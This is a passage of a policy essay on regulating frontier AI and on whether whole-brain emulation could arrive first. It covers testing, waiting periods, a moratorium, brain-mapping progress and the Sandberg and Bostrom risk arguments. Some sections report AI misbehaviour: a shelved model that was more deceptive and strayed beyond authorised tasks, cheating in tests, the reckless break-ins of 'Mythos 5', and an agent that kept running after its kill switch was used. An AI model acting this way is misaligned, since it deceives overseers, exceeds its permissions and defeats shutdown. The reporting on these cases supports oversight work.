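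Mandatory risk assessment and outside testing would apply to whatever design a company chose. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which would go beyond an executive order by President Trump. By the end of November, he had expanded this request into an outline for legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they first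 use it internally, and before they release it. The earlier assessments matter because all four Claude incidents happened during testing and none involved an ordinary customer.

Evaluators inside a company could inspect the training itself as well as the finished model, and OpenAI has begun a trial of this. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining among other things whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The post reasonably concludes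 that this is valuable work but falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Stopping a model and making developers wait

A test changes little if a company can ignore the result. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had acted on a bad result by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so it seems to have been better in at least that respect. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a less scrupulous company could have released the earlier model anyway. Shelving a release also does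 not prevent a developer from using the model internally, perhaps to build its successor.

Amodei would let the authorities block internal training and use, as well as release, if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's lobbyists had earlier supported a much weaker rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the company's draft would let the government block a release only where a model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report the danger to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. GPT-6.1 Astra's failings would probably not have met that standard. Deception in a test is a warning about future models, but the government could not act on it under a law that requires a specific, imminent disaster.

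Waiting periods would slow rapid self-improvement much more than gradual development, and they do not require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer with a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. If each generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from 12 months to about 15. If self-improvement shortened the work to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to about four months and reduce the number of generations from twelve a year to three.

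Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor. If each development cycle took a month, this wait would still allow about eight generations a year, so it is useful mainly as a rehearsal. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and has moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment. If a wait applied only to large improvements, a developer could avoid it by advancing in many small steps. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had been through a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

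Some critics want a longer delay. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His description is fair, since the policy is intended to keep people involved in AI self-improvement rather than to prevent it. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improvement outright, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

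### A moratorium

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a general halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot determine what goals it will have. They expect a superhuman system built by anything like present methods to pursue aims incompatible with human survival, and its makers to get only one attempt. They would put all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring and make it illegal to own nine or more of the best 2024 chips without such monitoring. They would also stop the publication of research that makes AI more powerful, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

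The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, has published a draft treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations per second at its peak. Sixteen of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10^22 in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use unless better methods let developers do more with the same computing power, which is why the treaty would also restrict AI research. People could still use existing systems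 considered safe, and governments could meanwhile pursue other routes to greater intelligence, possibly including emulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei mainly about whether careful work can make present methods safe enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that it can without arguing for it. The falling rates of cheating and recklessness give Amodei some support, since developers seem able to reduce these faults once they know about them. But Anthropic discovered the recklessness of Mythos 5 only after the break-ins, and with a superhuman system the company might not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

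The evidence so far makes a good case for outside testing, blocking powers and waiting periods. The case for a moratorium depends more on how present faults would grow in systems nobody has built, although rapid self-improvement would make that case much stronger. A moratorium could also do more harm, because a long halt to AI research could delay cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later.

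### What is already law

A few requirements are already law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Neither law requires a company to wait between generations of models or to get permission before training one.

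Congress has passed none of the main federal proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would have independent organisations assess the largest developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting it down. This can be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent kept running after someone used its kill switch, and people had to stop it manually.

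An older bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to WLRN, a summary of their bill defines such AI to include systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". If a court counted an emulation as AI, a faithful copy of an ordinary person might fall under that definition. To let emulation research continue during a moratorium, a legislature would have to write an explicit exception.

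### Can anyone recognise an unsafe design?

The most serious objection to design control is that nobody can yet list the unsafe designs. In an essay that Common Dreams cites, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. Anthropic's experience supports their argument, since its researchers had full access to Mythos 5 and still missed the problem.

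Supporters of design control can answer that a regulator does not need a complete list. It can require the developer to show that a system is safe, much as drug companies must do for a medicine before selling it. A waiting period requires even less knowledge, because it applies to every large advance. If tests are this unreliable, the objection supports stronger controls over weaker ones, which is how Westover and Sheffield use it. The drug comparison is imperfect, because a medical trial can be conclusive only because a medicine cannot recognise that it is in a trial and change its behaviour. Until researchers can reliably detect reward-seeking in the models that companies release, a developer's proof of safety will be somewhat weak, and a regulator that insists on strong proof will in effect impose a moratorium.

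### Foreign rivals and protected incumbents

Controls in one country may also let another take the lead. If the leading country is nine months ahead and its developers wait 90 days between generations while its rival does not wait, the lead would be gone after about three generations. Amodei opposes a general pause for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine slower development with continued restrictions on chip exports.

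Advocates of a moratorium reply that an unsafe system would threaten the country that built it as well as everyone else, so China has its own reasons to agree. That does not guarantee that either side would keep its word, so the draft treaty relies on counting and inspecting chips, which are harder to hide than software because few factories can make the best ones. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would help supporters of either policy, since a short wait and a long halt both depend on checking what others are doing. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest beginning that would give each side some practice in telling the other about its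 failures.

A different complaint is that the rules would mainly benefit the companies asking for them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large companies can pay for lawyers and auditors, and withstand months of delay, more easily than new ones can. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, describing compulsory federal testing as a "veto point on the future of AI". Whoever controlled the veto could use it to protect favoured firms.

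There are reasons to take the charge seriously. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, points out that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which contained few of the measures in Amodei's essay. But Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the leading companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would most burden whichever company had just made the biggest advance, because it would give rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have followed the rules, which a company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to request.

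The risk to competition depends largely on the details. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx writes that the FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new laboratory would be well below both thresholds. amuseonx worries more about a shortage of licensed assessors, because a growing company might run out of money while waiting nine months for an appointment. Congress could reduce that danger by paying to train more assessors and setting a deadline for their decisions, although approving models automatically when the deadline passed would undo much of the protection.

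## Which technology arrives first and how much warning it gives

The arrival date of each technology determines how long governments can spend perfecting rules for engineered AI and how long they can put off laws for emulations. Current forecasts suggest that engineered AI will reach human level before emulations work, probably by many years. It is much less clear how soon emulations would follow, because general AI could do much of the remaining research.

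### What brain models could do by the end of 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, so it ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. The leading model, which Zanichelli and colleagues call BAAIWorm, joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and crawls in realistic zigzags. It cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections are fixed, and it does not copy any particular worm.

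The worm's wiring diagram is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what a model built from the diagram alone would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

In September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the map for general readers. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the map has more than 300 million connections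 and that the reconstruction depended almost entirely on AI.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from the 2024 Berkeley work, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body.

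The Berkeley model is respectable science but far from an uploaded fly. Little of it came from measurement, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The map supplied only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Software estimated from the images which chemical each synapse uses. Every neuron received the same firing threshold and the same timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Experimenters tested the model's predictions by switching on particular neurons in living flies, and only some held.

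Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but it looks very unlikely to succeed. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan roughly a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified neurons.

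*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data. Computing power is no longer the main difficulty. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons notes that the team had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells. As a result, most of the connections in the simulated network were invented.

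Some of those data are getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years, and that paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars might be enough. One reason is a Google program that reduces human checking about eightyfold. Another is a way of labelling neurons in different colours so that software can tell them apart.

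Recording living brains is harder to improve than imaging dead tissue, which researchers can do as slowly as they like. A living animal moves, and light does not reach far into its brain. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, or about 1 percent of a mouse's. Progress on larger brains will therefore probably depend on inferring what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

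### When emulation might arrive

Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model, which ran the same calculation 100,000 times with different random inputs, produced a range of arrival dates. Each run picked a level of detail that emulation might require, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices. These determined when a project could afford the hardware. The run also picked a year within the next three decades for serious scanning research to begin, then about ten years for the scanning to succeed and a much more variable period for the neuron models. Emulation arrived at

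T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

the latest of the three dates. If hardware was ready in 2048, scanning in 2042 and neuron models in 2055, for example, the run gave 2055.

Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it did so by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 percent. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough for emulation.

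These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Sandberg assumed that computer performance would follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Switching to a plain exponential curve, which fitted the long-term trend but missed a recent acceleration, moved the median by half a century, from 2064 to 2115. The model also made no allowance for AI that could do research.

Schons's forecast is more recent and draws on discussions with more than 50 researchers. A well-tested model of a fly or young zebrafish might take three to eight years, and its data might cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic, and thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later,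 between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The budget also assumes that prices will keep falling. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at present prices. Reducing that to about $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall from about $100, the figure in recent work on small animals, to one cent.

Even if emulation succeeds in the 2040s, the first emulations might not be copies of particular people. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains without one person's memories and character. This would complicate things for people who want to choose carefully whom to emulate first, because a copy of a chosen person would have to come later.

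In February and March 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about when computers might first have subjective experience. They gave a median probability of 50 percent that the first such mind would be a machine learning system and 15 percent that it would be a brain simulation. They gave 20 percent to nobody ever creating one.

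The respondents thought a brain simulation more likely than a machine-learning system to be capable of experience (88 percent versus 70 percent), but they expected machine learning to come first because it already exists and attracts far more money. Some also mentioned large brain-simulation projects that had failed to meet their goals.

The 15 percent figure is the chance that the first digital mind will be an emulation, which is different from the chance that emulations will arrive before human-level engineered AI. Someone who thinks language models can never be conscious could expect the first digital mind to be an emulation and still expect engineered AI to outperform people decades earlier. The chance that emulations will arrive before human-level engineered AI is therefore probably lower than 15 percent. The sample also leans towards people who consider digital minds plausible or important,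 according to the survey's report.

### The forecasts for engineered AI

Leading AI developers expect a much earlier arrival for artificial general intelligence (AGI), engineered AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg's term suggests a lower standard than Hassabis's, so the two are predicting slightly different things.

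Both men helped to found a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them inside knowledge and perhaps a reason for optimism. But Hassabis's forecast points to 2028 or 2029 and Schons's to about 2048, so even if Hassabis is ten years too early and Schons is right, engineered AI still comes first by almost a decade.

The emulation-first strategy therefore has to close a gap of nearly 20 years. More money could bring emulation forward somewhat, but animals would still need time to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. The alternative is a moratorium on engineered AI lasting most of that time. A pause of two or three years would be useful for safety research but would do very little to change which technology arrives first.

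### What it would take to scan and run one person

The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition gives the most detailed account of the cost. Its figures are rough calculations, many made with an AI model's help, but it shows enough of the working for readers to see which steps matter.

It begins with the scan. Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years for a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would need roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The cheaper method is to swell the tissue and use light microscopes. In a recent demonstration, one such microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate it would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. A faster kind of microscope collects data 56 times as quickly, which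 gives

900,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years.

A project could thus finish in a year with 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers, for about $4 billion in equipment.

The $4 billion estimate is best read as a target for engineers. Its weak step is the factor of 56, because the faster microscopes exist but do not yet produce images sharp enough for this work. The method that davidad costed in 2023 would take about six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times as many as this estimate. Several rounds of chemical staining would also multiply the time and cost.

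The next step is to run the model. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If a computer updates each one 10,000 times a second, at about eight calculations per update, it must perform

1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 calculations per second.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Programmers could reduce the total by a factor of 10 to 50 by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

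After that, memory is the bottleneck. The computer has to store the current state of every synapse, even the idle ones. The central estimate is about two million gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so

2,000,000 / 80 = 25,000 chips,

which the memo rounds to 20,000. Its full range is 10,000 to 40,000. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the central figure comes to $40,000 an hour.

Only the figure at the top of that range includes every synapse. The lower figures rest on the untested assumption that modellers can delete the weakest connections without changing how the person thinks. The level of detail needed is even more uncertain. The old roadmap estimated that level 5, in the middle of the range experts favoured in 2008, would require 10^22 calculations per second, about 700 times the memo's figure before any savings. If the roadmap's estimate is closer to the truth, nobody could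 afford an emulation on present chips.

However, if human emulation arrives in the 2040s, it will run on newer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every three years. After 21 years and seven halvings, the $40,000 hour would cost about $310. An emulation running at five times human speed would do five hours of work in that hour, at about $60 each. So the memo's argument that emulations would be ruinously expensive holds for the next few years but is much weaker for 2047. Engineered AI would also become cheaper, and could easily remain better value.

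An emulation can run only as fast as its chips can finish each update, which covers 100 microseconds of brain activity. To run at five times human speed, the chips must finish an update in 20 microseconds. Simulating the neurons takes about 11 of those, which leaves about nine for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds per update, less than simulating the neurons takes.

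More chips would speed up the calculation but not the messages between them. At a hundred times human speed, the calculation and messages together would have to fit into one microsecond, which is about as long as a single exchange across the network takes. Salamon's emulations, which run a thousand times as fast as people, would therefore need a different kind of hardware rather than a larger data centre of the present kind.

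### From general AI to the first emulation

Schons's date is based on the assumption that AI will help with some parts of the work without transforming the whole. The forum memo covers the case in which a far more capable AI takes over everything except the physical experiments. Tracing neurons through images would then take almost no human labour, but three slow steps would remain.

Researchers would first have to learn how neurons change with experience. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would probably need at least two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them. The memo allows three to twelve months for this stage. Scanning a mouse, running the model and comparing its behaviour with the animal's would take another two to four months. The human scan would take two to four months more.

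These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, six months might be possible if nearly everything worked the first time, but in practice the work would probably take more than a year. A cautious project might also test monkeys before killing a human volunteer to scan the brain.

The memo moves rather quickly from AGI to superintelligence. An AI as good as an ordinary neuroscientist would not solve every problem of software and experimental design at once, so the memo's schedule might start some years after the date when Hassabis expects AGI. The schedule also requires somebody to spend around $10 billion on equipment. But it could also be too long, because the memo rules out a fundamentally better scanning method after admittedly little investigation. Its reason is sensible, since any method has to extract millions of gigabytes from a brain at a resolution of about 15 nanometres,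 but it is risky to assume that a superintelligent AI could find no better way.

Schons would probably object to the whole calculation. Brain emulation involves dozens of steps that must happen in order, and a large gain on one does little for the others. Much of the skill also comes from years of laboratory practice. These are good reasons to doubt the seven-month figure, but weaker reasons to doubt an estimate of five or ten years, which would still be much sooner than the late 2040s.

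When emulation arrives therefore depends heavily on when engineered AI does. If AGI arrives in 2029 and emulation takes three more years, the first emulation could exist in 2032, 16 years earlier than a legislature planning for 2048 would expect.

By then, AI would probably do most jobs more cheaply than emulations, so there may be little demand for emulations as workers. Some respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* pointed to another source of demand, people who want to upload themselves. A rich person who is dying may pay for this even if AI labor is cheaper. This demand would produce a few very expensive emulations rather than a new workforce, so the law of personhood and ownership would become urgent before Hanson's wage problem did.

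### What people could see coming

Outsiders should be able to see signs of emulation research. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. A government that watched orders for lasers, cameras and precision stages would have a fair chance of noticing such a project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so outsiders could also keep track of most of them. The chips would be easier to hide, because many data centres hold far more than the 20,000 needed.

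Emulations of smaller animals would give the most useful warning that human emulation is approaching. A fly has several hundred times as many neurons as a worm, a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. A team that could emulate none of the smaller animals would be very unlikely to succeed with a person. Successes with flies and mice would also show what faulty emulations are like, which would help people writing safety rules.

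Researchers might emulate a zebrafish or a fly before the worm. Schons explains that the worm is surprisingly difficult to study because its head swings about and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Critics often cite the lack of a worm emulation as proof that the field is not making progress. Anyone who relied on a worm emulation for warning could miss real progress elsewhere.

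False alarms are a problem too. Eon's announcement led the press to talk about uploading consciousness. According to Popular AI, hobbyists connected fly models to Doom, Minecraft and Bitcoin trading after the fly data became public. These demonstrations show very little about emulation, because the person who connects a neuron to a game control decides what its activity means. An official who saw an "uploaded fly" in the news every few months would soon stop paying attention.

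A test that a clever demonstration could not pass would give better warning. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model avoids the smell while a model of an untrained fly does not. To pass, a project would have to read a particular animal's memory from its tissue, which is the ability that matters most for copying a person. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for success, and want tests that cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. Agreeing on such tests would improve the warning and take few resources.

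Engineered AI does not pass through recognisable animal stages, such as a fly, on the way to human level, because a language model may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. New abilities can also spread immediately. One respondent in *Futures with Digital Minds* observed that a new ChatGPT model is available to hundreds of millions of users as soon as OpenAI releases it. The first emulation would run on thousands of chips, so at present prices it could not spread nearly as fast.

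Engineered AI is arriving with some warning. Companies release new models every few months, and their founders publicly predict AGI within a few years. These signs are better evidence of when it will arrive than of how dangerous it will be. Anthropic's tests before release, for example, did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave on the open internet. The signs also become less striking as people get used to them. Another respondent suggested that people have grown used to systems that would have seemed conscious to them if they had appeared suddenly five or ten years ago.

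People know fairly well what a faithful emulation would be like, but it could plausibly arrive at any time from the early 2030s to the end of the century, or never. Lawmakers can therefore prepare for emulations without knowing when they will arrive, whereas with engineered AI they know mainly that they have little time.

### Whether a sharp threshold would spoil the warning

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a nearly finished emulation is almost useless. If so, there might be no early products or growing industry to alert everyone else. The animal experiments would still continue, so neuroscientists would see much more of the progress than investors or the general public would.

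The threshold may also be less sharp than it appears. A model without the rules for learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes before it went wrong. With better rules it might last an hour, then a day. Researchers could measure this improvement long before anyone had a copy that stayed sane for years. As a simple precedent, software trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. That software only imitates the activity and is not an emulation, but the same sort of measurement would work for an emulation.

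A gradual increase in how long emulations stay faithful would be easy to track, which would improve the warning. But the warning might also come later, because an emulation that stayed faithful for only an hour could already be valuable if its owner restarted it from a saved state for every task, as in Shulman's superorganisms. Useful emulations might then appear well before anybody had built one fit to live a whole life, and the first ones would be the kind that owners delete most often.

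How much warning a working mouse emulation gives depends mainly on how fast research is moving. In Schons's forecast, one arrives in the 2030s, roughly ten to fifteen years before a working human emulation. In the forum memo's schedule, the human scan could be finished two to four months after the mouse test, leaving a parliament less than a single session to respond.

If research stays slow, governments can wait for milestones. A few lawyers and economists could work on the main problems now, and ministers could put off the bill until somebody passed the trained-fly test. Waiting would let them learn more about the technology and waste less effort if it never came. A serious mouse project would be the signal to finish the law on ownership and copying.

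If general AI speeds up the research, it would be a mistake to wait for a mouse emulation before passing a law. A legislature could write the law without knowing when human emulation will arrive. The human scan is the easiest step to regulate, because it destroys a brain, takes months and requires a very large laboratory. A law could forbid scanning a person for emulation without a licence, and withhold licences until rules on consent, ownership and security were in place. It would impose almost no burden while the technology remained impossible.

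Engineered AI offers no such convenient point at the last moment. A new model may come from the same data centre as the previous one, and the people training it may not know what it can do until they have finished. Rules that take effect only when a test reveals danger will sometimes come too late, so requirements such as outside inspection and waiting periods must be in force before the test. If Legg is right, governments may have little more than a year to pass these requirements.

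## Whether promoting emulation would lower the total risk

After emulations arrived, people would still face a second transition, to engineered AI. An emulation-first strategy therefore has to lower the total risk of the whole sequence, including the risk that emulation research produces something other than emulations. Emulations could be safer than engineered AI without the strategy achieving this.

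Sandberg (2011), in *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, sets up the comparison with four probabilities. If engineered AI comes first, P1 is the chance of surviving its arrival and P2 is the chance of surviving the later invention of emulation. If emulations come first, P3 is the chance of surviving their arrival and P4 is the chance of surviving the engineered AI that follows. Emulation first is safer when

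P3 × P4 > P1 × P2.

Sandberg and most colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute assumed that P2 would be high, because a world that had survived engineered AI would have a friendly superintelligence to help it with emulation. If P2 is set to 1, promoting emulation lowers the total risk only if P4 is greater than P1 / P3. Suppose emulations bring a one-in-ten chance of disaster when they arrive, so that P3 is 0.9. To break even, they must then make surviving the later arrival of engineered AI about 11 percent more likely than it would be without them.

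Sandberg was not confident that promoting emulation would lower the total risk, since a world of emulations has more brainpower but no superintelligence. The institute spent a month on the question, and Sandberg found it "deeply annoying" how uncertain the answer remained. Sandberg still favoured speeding up uploading, but admitted that the arguments that it would reduce the risk were not much stronger than those that it would increase it.

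### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom discusses the same question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he considers three supposed benefits of emulations and has doubts about all of them.

One supposed benefit of emulation is that people understand how human minds behave. Bostrom replied in 2014 that they have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and that engineers could design an AI to be understood, whereas nobody designed the brain that way. His point about design is weaker now, because developers often cannot explain what a language model does, although they can record everything that happens inside one, which nobody can do with a living brain.

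Another argument for promoting emulation is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom suspects that this may require a more faithful copy than an employer would need. Supporters expect that a copy able to do someone's job would also have most of that person's motives. Some brain injuries change a person's character but leave most of their skills intact, so Bostrom's worry seems realistic. He also points out that human beings are often not very nice. A reader in the study group suggested emulating elephants because they don't hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

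The remaining benefit is a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones. Emulations might use computers inefficiently, which would leave less of a hardware overhang. They might also be faster and more numerous than people but no cleverer. Bostrom is not sure that either of these would make the take-off slow, and the sharp threshold that Hanson and Yudkowsky expected would make it more sudden. Bostrom also sees a drawback in a slow take-off, because it would make divided power more likely.

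Bostrom is more hopeful about how emulations would affect the second transition. It should be less explosive, because the new AI would arrive in a world that already had many fast minds. Supervisors closer to the AI in ability should find it easier to control, especially if some were smarter than any human. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. This last advantage is hard to reconcile with the worry about divided power, since a take-off slow enough for everyone to catch up would eliminate the leader's lead.

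Bostrom thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but the total risk is unclear once the second is added. He also fears that an attempt to build emulations would produce neuromorphic AI instead, which he regards as more dangerous than either emulation or engineered AI.

He thinks promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI alone. Sandberg's inequality shows why. If P3 is 0.9, the first transition removes a tenth of whatever chance of survival there was, so emulations have less to make up for when that chance was already low. If P1 is 0.70, they have to raise the chance of surviving the second transition to 0.78, a gain of 8 percentage points. If P1 is only 0.14, they have to raise it to about 0.16, a gain of less than 2 points.

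Promoting emulation also looks better to someone who is not very worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or divided power, and who expects emulation and engineered AI to arrive at about the same time, because promotion can change which comes first only if the two are close. It also looks better to someone who wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want advanced technology early, because it might save them from dying of old age. But once they have a decent chance of living for centuries anyway, they have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe and should become more cautious.

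### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop on these questions after its 2011 Singularity Summit. It included an expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from specialists. The group gave a roughly 14 percent chance of a good outcome if engineered AI came first. That is the pessimistic case, in which emulation needs to help only slightly. Researchers at the institute generally agreed that it would be safer if faithful emulations came first, but the workshop participants still advised against speeding up emulation technology.

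One reason was that the group expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before a whole brain emulation. The group apparently found the considerations on each side about equal, because it settled the matter with a tiebreaker. It judged that work on emulation would, if anything, bring some form of superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

This advice is weaker evidence than it may seem. The organisers admitted that their elicitation had many shortcomings, and it was not obvious what counted as a good outcome. Wei Dai, who had argued for waiting until emulations could do the safety research, asked whether the 14 percent included partial successes, such as an AI that filled the universe with pleasure and nothing else. Dai also pointed out that if sooner is worse, the tiebreaker is equally a reason not to speed up engineered AI, and the institute agreed. The workshop therefore gave a reason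 not to hurry either technology, but no reason to prefer engineered AI to emulation. The AI industry has since sped up the development of engineered AI enormously.

### Eth's reply

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premises. Eth accepts that engineered AI would eventually follow emulations and that this second transition would be much more dangerous, but sees this as a reason to want emulations first, because they could help with it.

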